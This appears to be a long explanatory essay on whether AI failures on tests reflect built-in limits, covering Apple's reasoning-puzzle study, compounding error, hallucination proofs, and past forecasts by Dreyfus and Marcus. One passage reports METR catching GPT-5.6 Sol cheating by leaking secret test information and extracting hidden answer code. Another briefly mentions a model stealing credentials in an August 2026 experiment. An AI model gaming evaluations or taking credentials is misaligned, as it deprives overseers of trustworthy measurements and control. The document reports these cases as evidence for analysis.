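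Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying these enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the story, adds that Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript about the enzymes. He fears that Anthropic used the drafts to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

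The dispute mixes the question of who deserves credit with the question of what Claude can do. If Mestre's group found the system first but his drafts never reached the model, Claude independently rediscovered something that specialists had needed years to work out. That would weaken Anthropic's claim to priority but still be good evidence of Claude's skill. If the drafts did reach the model, the agents may have been recalling Mestre's work, much as GPT-5 had retrieved other people's proofs. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so for now the enzyme is weak evidence that Claude has this ability, and no evidence that it lacks it.

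### Performance and competence

Failed tests seem more informative than debunked announcements, since the system at least attempted the task, but a system can fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, makes this argument in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He distinguishes competence, which is what a system has the internal capacity to do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion under whatever constraints apply. Linguists have long applied this distinction to people. Someone who loses track of a very long sentence may still know the grammar but have run out of memory.

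Firestone applies it to programs that recognise images. Researchers had found abstract patterns that such programs confidently labelled as everyday objects, which looked like proof that the programs didn't see as people do. But the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "an abstract pattern". When experimenters gave people the same restricted choice, they picked the program's label far more often than chance, so part of the apparent difference came from the rules of the test. Firestone recommends giving people and machines the same constraints before drawing conclusions about what either lacks.

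Many of the limits on what language models show in tests come from how people elicit their abilities, including which questions they ask. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten major open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that the older models Sol and Fable then proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces, once people knew to ask. Unless those models found the published proof online, they had the ability before anyone noticed it.

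The distinction between performance and competence can be abused, because an enthusiast could dismiss every failure as mere performance and credit a model with any competence. So anyone who claims that a model has a hidden ability should say what change would bring it out, and then make that change. Danger also depends on performance, since an ability that nobody can elicit does no harm. But users may elicit abilities that testers missed, because testers stop after a few attempts and millions of users keep trying.

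### Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent dispute about a failed test began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one
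- Checker Jumping, in which two colours of counter swap sides along a line
- River Crossing, in which pairs of people share a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with standard versions, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both fell to zero. They concluded that longer reasoning delays the collapse but does not remove the underlying limit. Some readers took the study as proof that language models cannot reason at all.

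*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that appeared within days, argues that the experiment mistook a failure to type out the answer for a failure to reason. Its acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging point concerns the River Crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles of that size and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

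The reply's other main point is that some answers were too long to write down. The number of moves in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple argument. To move *n* discs, the solver has to shift the top *n* − 1 discs out of the way, move the largest disc, and then put the other *n* − 1 back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

M(*n*) = 2 × M(*n* − 1) + 1

One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and *n* discs take 2^*n* − 1. Ten discs need 1,023 moves and 15 discs need 32,767. The models had a limit of about 64,000 tokens for their working and answer together. Even at two tokens per move, which is fewer than a move normally takes, the solution for 15 discs would need 65,534 tokens. A person who knew the method and wrote one move per second would need more than nine hours to write out that solution.

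Long answers also give a model more chances to slip. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and the slips are independent, it will solve the ten-disc puzzle about 36% of the time and the 15-disc puzzle almost never. To solve the 15-disc puzzle half the time, it could slip no more than about once in 47,000 moves. Accuracy can therefore collapse without any sudden loss of understanding. When the reply's writer asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, models could supply one, although the trials were few and the program is in many textbooks.

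Some of Apple's findings hold up despite these objections. A ten-disc solution fits easily within the token limit, yet the models had largely failed by that size. Supplying the correct method in the prompt barely helped. As the puzzles approached the point of collapse, the models also wrote out less reasoning, though they had tokens to spare. The result hardest to reconcile with the reply is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11. This is probably because Tower of Hanoi is much more common in training text, which supports the critics' suspicion that the models were relying on familiar examples.

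Later systems have done long, exact work of a harder kind. Astra's successful attempts at the Erdős conjectures lasted between five and 84 hours, and Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step. This work does not retest Apple's puzzles, and Astra, unlike the 2025 models, could run its proof through Lean and correct the errors. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether a model could produce a long answer without slips or tools, whereas Epoch tested whether an agent could find and repair its slips. Epoch's test matters more for deciding whether to worry about agents.

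### When passing the test is not success

Tests can also make a system look better than it is. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard benchmark for AI programming, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether it works. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

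Flawed tests lower the score by rejecting correct work, while prior exposure raises it by letting a model recall answers instead of working them out. The two faults can also combine, since a model that remembers the original programmers' fix may pass a test that rejects other correct answers. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Critics who had pointed to the remaining failures and companies that had advertised the successes were both relying on a flawed benchmark.

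A model may also cheat. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

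| How METR treats attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may penalize Sol on tasks it could have done honestly. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest estimate at nearly seven weeks of full-time human work and the lowest at little more than one long day.

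Whether a failed test weakens warnings about AI depends on how the model failed. A model that extracts the answer from a hidden file gets a zero under standard scoring because it hasn't done the assigned programming task. But it has found and exploited a weakness in a computer system, and that ability is relevant to the risk of takeover.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

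Epoch's benchmark has unusual precautions against cheating. Its checker runs in a separate, isolated environment, confirms that the model has proved exactly the conjecture it was given, and rejects any proof that assumes extra axioms. This strictness also causes more false failures. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model could find a brilliant argument and use up its $300 before it finished translating the argument into Lean.

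### When a failed test is good evidence

A simple rule of probability shows how much a failure should change anyone's mind. Suppose that a system without the ability always fails. Then

odds of ability after a failure = odds before × P(failure | ability)

where P(failure | ability) is the chance that a system with the ability would fail the test anyway. If that chance is close to one, the failure shows almost nothing. If it is close to zero, the failure is nearly decisive.

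Astra proved one of the Erdős conjectures in one of three attempts. That is a tiny sample, but suppose its true success rate on such a conjecture is one third. An observer who was 50% confident that Astra had the ability should still be 40% confident after one failure. Three failures in a row would happen 30% of the time, and Astra averaged about three attempts, including the benchmark run, on each of those 56 unsolved conjectures. After ten failures, the observer's confidence should be below 2%.

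The calculation for repeated attempts assumes that the failures are independent. They aren't if the test itself is at fault. A model could attempt River Crossing with six pairs and a three-person boat a thousand times, and the thousandth failure would be as uninformative as the first. Repetition can reveal bad luck but not a broken test, so a failure is good evidence of inability only under further conditions:

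- the task has a solution, and the scoring accepts any correct one;
- the answer fits within the limits on length, time and money;
- testers have tried several prompts and whatever tools the system would have in real use;
- the model was attempting the task, and not looking for a way round it;
- the conclusion concerns the system that the testers used, with the same tools.

Apple's River Crossing test with three pairs and a two-person boat meets most of these conditions. The solution is only 11 moves long, and Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times. The result is good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working without tools, could not reliably solve a small puzzle that a patient person can. A critic can cite it to support premise 1 for that model. The critic would have to give the puzzle to an agent that can write and run a search program before extending the claim to that agent.

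## Whether the limits of language models are built in

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a River Crossing puzzle that a patient person can solve in 11 moves. According to premise 2 of the argument from failure, later systems of the same kind will keep failing in such ways, because the failures result from the kind of system they are rather than from the technology being new. Several researchers have argued for this, and two groups have offered mathematical proofs.

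Arguments that language models have built-in limits may apply to a model working alone, to a model with tools, or to every possible machine. Some of these limits also apply to people, who can be dangerous despite them.

### Compounding error

Yann LeCun's best-known argument is a piece of arithmetic. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. If every step has a probability *e* of going wrong, and the errors are independent, then

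P(no errors in *n* steps) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If a language model has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 37%. For 500 steps, it is 0.7%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the use of this calculation for language models to LeCun in 2023 and argues that it is accurate only when the errors are independent.

The limits of language models probably aren't built in, but the effect of this is easy to misjudge. When a task allows no errors, a second error does no further harm to a run that has already failed, so at a given error rate, more runs avoid errors entirely if the errors come in clusters. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps, but always ten steps in a row, would get through 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the formula as an upper limit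 on success because one error may make the next more likely, but for such tasks that makes the formula a lower limit.

Clusters make it harder to recover from a mistake. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates the chance of failure at step *t* as *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1), where *q* is the failure rate when everything so far is correct and *c* is the influence of earlier errors that remain in the text. If both were 1%, the failure rate would reach 2.7% by step 100. These values are only illustrative, since the paper does not fit the formula to data.

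LeCun's calculation also assumes that a single error ruins the whole result. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) accepts any output within a set distance of the correct one, but its measure of distance never lets later tokens undo an earlier mistake. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) claims that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. A model working alone cannot delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and try again, and an agent can replace a faulty file.

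If the system catches and corrects a share *k* of its errors, the formula becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *k*))^*n*. If it corrects nine in ten, the chance of completing 500 steps rises from 0.7% to 61%, but the chance of completing 5,000 steps is still only 0.7%. Correcting nine errors in ten therefore makes the feasible task only ten times longer, so LeCun's point still holds for very long tasks unless the checking is nearly perfect.

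How well models correct themselves depends on what they can check their answers against. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without outside feedback. Its score fell because it changed right answers to wrong ones. That was before developers trained models to reason at length. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a small example of the difference this training makes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

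Outside checks help more. GPT-6 Astra could work on an Erdős conjecture for days because the proof checker Lean rejected every invalid step. Few jobs come with a checker like that. An agent can at least run a program to test it, but it can't quickly test a business strategy, and it may discover its mistake only when it is too late to fix.

Compounding error limits people too. An accountant who got one entry in 100 wrong and didn't correct the mistakes would almost never produce a correct ledger of 500 entries, which is why accountants reconcile their books. For both humans and machines, the severity of this limit depends on how well the work is checked, so it isn't inherent to language models.

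### A proof that hallucination is unavoidable

Hallucination looks like a better candidate, because there is a theorem about it. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) avoid the difficulty of defining truth in the real world by working in a formal world where every question has exactly one correct answer, which some computer program could in principle work out. A language model is also a program that turns a question into an answer. It counts as hallucinating if, however long it is trained, it still gets at least one question wrong.

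The proof uses diagonalisation. It lists all the models of some kind, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training, and then lists all possible questions. It defines the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. A variation makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions, and the result extends to any computable model, whatever its design or training data.

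Something similar can be done to a person. If someone may reply only "yes" or "no" to the question "Will you answer 'no'?", either reply is false. This reveals little about the person's intelligence, because the question is designed to make both replies false.

As evidence about real models, the theorem has the same weakness. It shows that every model errs in some possible world, but not that it errs often in ours. Even "infinitely many" errors can be rare. There are infinitely many square numbers, yet they make up only one in a thousand of the first million whole numbers and one in a million of the first trillion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers little insight into probabilities.

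They also say that the general theorem does not apply to models that get information about the truth from outside their training examples, for instance by searching a database. Adding a calculator is not enough, because a model with a calculator is still a program, and someone could define a truth that this program gets wrong. Looking up the answer gives the system access to the truth itself. A model that always replies "I don't know" also avoids hallucination, but the proof can apply as soon as it answers one question outside its training data.

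A more practical part of the work concerns problems that take too long to solve even though the method is simple. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* letters in a two-letter alphabet, so a full list for *n* = 40 has more than a trillion entries. The time existing models take to compute an answer grows much more slowly than 2^*n*, so at some length they must fail to produce the full list, as must people and every other machine. Kalai and colleagues add that no AI on a classical computer, however superhuman, can break the laws of computational complexity, for example in decryption.

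That is an inherent limit, and it counts against any forecast of an AI that can do literally anything. If modern encryption is as hard to break as most specialists believe, a superintelligence could not read encrypted files by calculation alone. This limit is less reassuring in practice because intruders usually steal the key. The model in the August 2026 experiment stole credentials, which required no mathematical breakthrough.

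### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination statistically. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that the problem can be fixed, but their argument is mathematical and others can check it.

They begin with pretraining, and compare writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Take a set of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and use the model to classify them, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's own rate of false statements then obeys

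error rate ≥ 2 × *m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *m* is the share of statements that it classifies wrongly, *V* is the number of acceptable answers to a question and *E* is the number of wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures a kind of miscalibration: how far the probabilities that the model assigns are out of line with how often such statements really occur. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small.

A question about someone's birthday has two acceptable replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of such statements and *δ* is close to zero, at least 19.5% of its answers will be false, even if the training text contains no errors.

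Birthdays are hard for language models because no pattern connects a person to a date. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it can learn an obscure person's birthday only if the date is in its training data. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good guide to how many are missing. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least about 20% wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates.

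Some of this research defines error in an odd way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework defines a fact as anything that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Astra's new proofs would be hallucinations by that definition. The 2025 result avoids this problem because it also applies to errors in the ordinary sense.

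The bound does not mean that every language model must make false statements. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but have not had the later training that can teach a model to decline to answer.

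In practice, it often teaches the opposite. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of an answer would score 0.6 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". They propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so the same guess would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, and the model would score higher by saying "I don't know".

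Declining to answer when unsure only works if a model has some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. Borella asserts that it has none, but Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a model's answers to questions about its own certainty, and the activity inside its network, helped predict whether its statements were accurate. These signals are imperfect, so some confident errors will remain, and a model that says "I don't know" still hasn't done the task.

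Like students bluffing in an exam, language models tend to guess when they lack an arbitrary fact and guessing is rewarded. Only the missing knowledge seems built in, and search tools can supply much of it. Hallucination is a good reason to check a model's output, but the mathematics does not show that models must keep hallucinating at today's rate.

### A proof that human-like AI is infeasible

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues claim to have proved a bolder theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). It states that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow too fast to be realistic. They conclude that any AI built in the near future can be at best a "decoy". *Combining Psychology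 With Artificial Intelligence*, a later article that relies on the proof, predicts that the sun will die before machine learning produces a human-level system.

Guerzhoy (2024) explains the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. An imaginary engineer can draw examples of situations paired with what people do in them. From these, the engineer must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds acceptably to new situations somewhat more often than random guessing would. The engineer needs to succeed only with some reasonable probability.

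Van Rooij and her colleagues connect this task to another, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already regard as intractable. Someone receives examples from an unknown source. Either a short, efficient program can predict the source perfectly, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to decide which. A learning method that worked on every source would solve this problem, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program did better than chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such method can be efficient.

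Guerzhoy objects that the proof covers "every source" of behaviour, while an engineer only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is far from arbitrary. People who play chess mostly obey its rules, and the scenes they look at have a regular structure. The hard cases might be sources that no human resembles, such as a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. Concluding from the proof that no method can work on human behaviour is like concluding that nobody can pack a particular suitcase because packing problems are hard in general.

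He also shows that the proof, if sound, would rule out things neural networks can already do. Its mathematical steps stay the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in the ImageNet collection", which neural networks learned to label in 2012. The same reasoning would even make it intractable to learn whether an image is darker or lighter than average grey.

One could repair the argument by claiming that people can follow any algorithm, so examples of human behaviour include the unlearnable cases after all. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is small. When they use pen and paper, the written steps could be part of the training data, which might make learning easier.

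The proof also leaves out a learner's starting assumptions, which researchers call inductive biases. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language studies, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as showing that learning is hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Real learners have such assumptions. For example, image-recognition networks became easier to train when their designers built in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture.

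Children also need biases to learn language. A child learns to talk from a limited number of examples, which would be impossible for a learner that had to be ready for any conceivable source of data. Presumably evolution gave children suitable biases. Nobody has shown whether engineers can find equally good ones, and Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite of the theorem.

As it stands, the proof sets limits on all general-purpose learners, including humans, but has little bearing on machines that learn from human data. Even a valid proof would not show that a decoy is harmless.

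### Understanding and world models

Many critics argue less formally that the limits are permanent because language models do not understand anything. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they combined in its training data, with no reference to meaning. A year earlier, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the idea with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns to imitate their messages but has never seen the things they talk about. When one of the people is attacked by a bear and asks for advice, the octopus cannot give any that is useful.

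Guerzhoy replies that whether a machine can learn to predict physical processes from data depends on its inductive biases and on what our universe is like. Pure reasoning about form and meaning cannot settle the question. The octopus is also a poor model of an agent, because an agent can act and observe the result. If an agent writes faulty code and runs it, the error message comes from the computer, not from other people's conversation.

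"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduced the parrot comparison as a warning, which critics overlook when they use the comparison as a reason for calm. Readers attribute meaning to fluent text, so a system without understanding can mislead them, and it can repeat the prejudices in its training data at great scale. The paper's account of what models lack supports concern about disruption.

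Researchers can now partly test whether a model only stitches words together by examining and altering its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activity corresponding to Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was using an intermediate fact, and had not just memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". The researchers work at Anthropic, which developed the model, and their tools explain only some of what happens inside it.

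Other evidence favours the critics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same general type as language models on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. They implied different, nonsensical laws for different samples of data. The network had learned to forecast orbits without learning the principle behind them. It was small and specialised, so the result does not show that the largest models have no grasp of physics.

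Neither experiment settles whether a model "understands", but they suggest that the answer varies by subject. A model can have a usable internal representation of American geography and a useless one of gravity. That fits the uneven abilities people observe, and it is hard to argue from it that the limits are inherent.

According to Borella, LeCun now holds that AI will have to develop an internal representation of physical reality, including three-dimensional space, cause and effect, and the fact that objects still exist when out of sight. A system with such a "world model" could work out the consequences of an action before taking it. Borella adds that this approach would require enormous amounts of video and sensor data and may turn out to be an expensive detour.

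LeCun may be right that text is a poor way to learn how objects move, and his argument is a serious one for robots that do physical work such as plumbing. It is weaker for work done on computers, where files, commands and error messages are already text and an agent can often try an action in a copy of the system first. His argument also applies only to language models, since he thinks machines with world models can go further.

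Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks cope badly with cases unlike their training data, and that they need to be combined with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to explicit facts. Kalai and colleagues agree that unfamiliar questions cause errors. They give the example of a model that may answer wrongly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because it has seen few questions like it. Marcus's solution is already partly available. An agent that writes and runs a program combines a neural network with a symbolic system, although the network still has to choose the right program. If Marcus is right that this combination solves the problem, the limit applies only to the model itself, not to a system that combines it with symbolic programs.

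### Brains as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a claim about every machine. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* has the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, so it argues directly from what AI cannot do to why nobody needs to worry. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the reasoning. In outline:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain, or the system of brain and mind, in software.
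2. The brain is a complex system.
3. Mathematics cannot produce models that predict complex systems accurately.
4. So human-level AI is impossible, and AI beyond human level is impossible too.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last one or two states, and that averages over time lose information about it. Data from its past are therefore a poor sample of its future. They apply this to conversation, in which each speaker's intentions keep changing, and conclude that no adequate body of training data for language exists.

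Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who worked at the same university as Smith, grants for the sake of argument that the brain is complex, but disputes the steps before and after that claim in Landgrebe and Smith's argument. An emulation copies how a system works in detail, whereas a simulation only has to produce the same results. Most AI researchers want the results, and those don't have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers have never been that reliable. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement.

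He also finds a gap in the third step. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no known type of mathematical model can bring machines to human level. To show that machines will never get there, they would also have to rule out types that nobody has invented yet, and he says they offer no proof of that.

The book's position is easier to test on language. One chapter argues that machines will not master human language, and Landgrebe and Smith have since said that ChatGPT gave them no reason to change their minds. They can defend this by setting a high standard for mastery, but then their conclusion depends mostly on that standard, because models now write, translate and follow complicated instructions well enough for millions of people to rely on them, even though no one has produced an exact mathematical model of a conversation.

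People can't predict conversations exactly either. They manage by making rough guesses and correcting misunderstandings, and a machine could do the same. The unpredictability of complex systems does limit what any intelligence can plan. A machine trying to control a whole economy would often predict wrongly, as central planners have. That makes some elaborate takeover stories less believable, but dictators have seized countries without being able to predict everything that would happen in them.

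## How past failures fared and what they predict

Even if nobody has shown that the limits of language models are built in, today's failures might still be a good guide to later years. Past failures give some idea of how good. For about sixty years, sceptics have listed things that computers cannot do and enthusiasts have predicted that computers would do them soon. Some of these predictions were specific enough to check.

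### Hubert Dreyfus and the limits of rules

In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such claims in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He pointed out that a ten-year-old had beaten an early chess program, and he compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

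Dreyfus expected the failures to continue because programs did not solve problems the way people do. A chess program examined possible moves one after another, which he called "counting out". With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead means considering 729 million sequences. A good player "zeroes in" on the promising part of the board without consciously searching. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus sorted tasks by how far explicit rules could capture them. He put chess and Go among the tasks where programs would struggle without human insight. He thought no program would be able to translate ordinary language or recognise distorted patterns.

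Many of these claims proved wrong. Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967, although he said he had only been describing the programs of 1965. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by searching through huge numbers of possible moves, a method Dreyfus had thought hopeless. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016, and by then neural networks were also translating text and recognising photographs.

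Dreyfus's explanation of why the early programs failed has held up much better. He argued that researchers could not write down common sense as a list of facts and rules, because people rely on skills and a feel for context that they cannot spell out. Researchers tried for decades, but their programs kept failing outside narrow subjects. The systems that eventually succeeded learned from examples. Dreyfus was largely right about programs built from written rules, but he was wrong to extend the conclusion to computers in general. Critics risk the same mistake if they conclude that no AI can do something because language models can't.

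Simon and Newell did no better. The chess championship took almost 40 years instead of the ten they predicted, and so did the theorem, if you count the proof of the Robbins conjecture that a program found in 1996. In 1965, Dreyfus was a better guide than they were to what computers would do by 1975, but a poor guide to what they would do by 2025.

### Gary Marcus's forecast of 2022

In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Gary Marcus made a more recent forecast in a *Scientific American* article, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*. He was answering a DeepMind executive who had declared that "the game is over" in the quest for human-level AI. Marcus listed failures of AI systems at the time. One image generator could not distinguish a red cube on a blue cube from a blue cube on a red one, and another drew astronauts riding horses when asked for a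 horse riding an astronaut. The language model GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic.

He expected "a winter of deflated expectations". He wrote that if AI stayed unreliable and kept failing in unusual situations, investment would dry up, leaving some advances in translation and recognition, "destructive deepfakes", and networks that waste energy.

The AI winter has not come, and investors put far more money into AI after 2022. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls Anthropic's stock market listing a blockbuster. Marcus's list of likely advances was also much too short, since it left out programming and mathematics. Later image generators can usually draw a horse riding an astronaut.

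AI is still unreliable, as Marcus said it would be if companies did not change their methods, but the money kept coming in. He overestimated how much this weakness would matter to buyers. His mistake is a problem for premise 3 of the argument from failure, which says that the threatened outcome requires the missing ability.

He was right that "the game is over" was premature and that deepfakes would spread, although how destructive they have been is harder to judge. It is too early to assess his statement that human-level AI was "likely decades away". Overall, he judged the technology's weaknesses well and its prospects badly, much as Dreyfus did.

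### How long hard benchmarks lasted

Benchmarks are easier to grade than essays because they come with dates and scores. ARC-AGI is a useful case because its designers set out to capture what AI lacks. It is a series of puzzles that most people can do without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The first version appeared in 2019 and lasted about five years, until OpenAI's o3 model scored above 75% in December 2024.

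The ARC Prize Foundation released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. In its tests, at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, but the best AI systems scored under 5%. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 with small interactive games without instructions. Players have to discover the goal by trying things, and they are scored on how efficiently they do so compared with people. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that would take specialists a long time.

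| Benchmark | Released | Best AI score at or near release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | About 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores date from the same day and differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages what it can see of its earlier moves. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for every company's models and treats the resulting 62.7% as the figure to compare with others. The 99.9% came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing a model's context. The 62.7% is well short of the human standard, but someone using Astra for real work would want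 the better harness, which removes about 37 points of the apparent weakness. ARC Prize did not claim that either score makes Astra a human-level intelligence.

The FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable either, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. Faulty problems could explain part of a low score, but not a rise from 5% to 97.6%. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra also solved the only problem in the set that no earlier AI had solved.

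A critic who used any of these three launch scores to predict what AI would be unable to do two years later would have been badly wrong. But people who build a hard benchmark leave out the tasks that current models can do, so a low launch score mostly reflects how they chose the tasks. Companies also know which benchmarks will attract attention and can train on similar tasks, so a model may improve faster on the benchmark than at anything else. And these three benchmarks are famous partly because models beat them so quickly. Robots still can't do most household chores, and no benchmark of those chores has been beaten within a year.

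### What still fails

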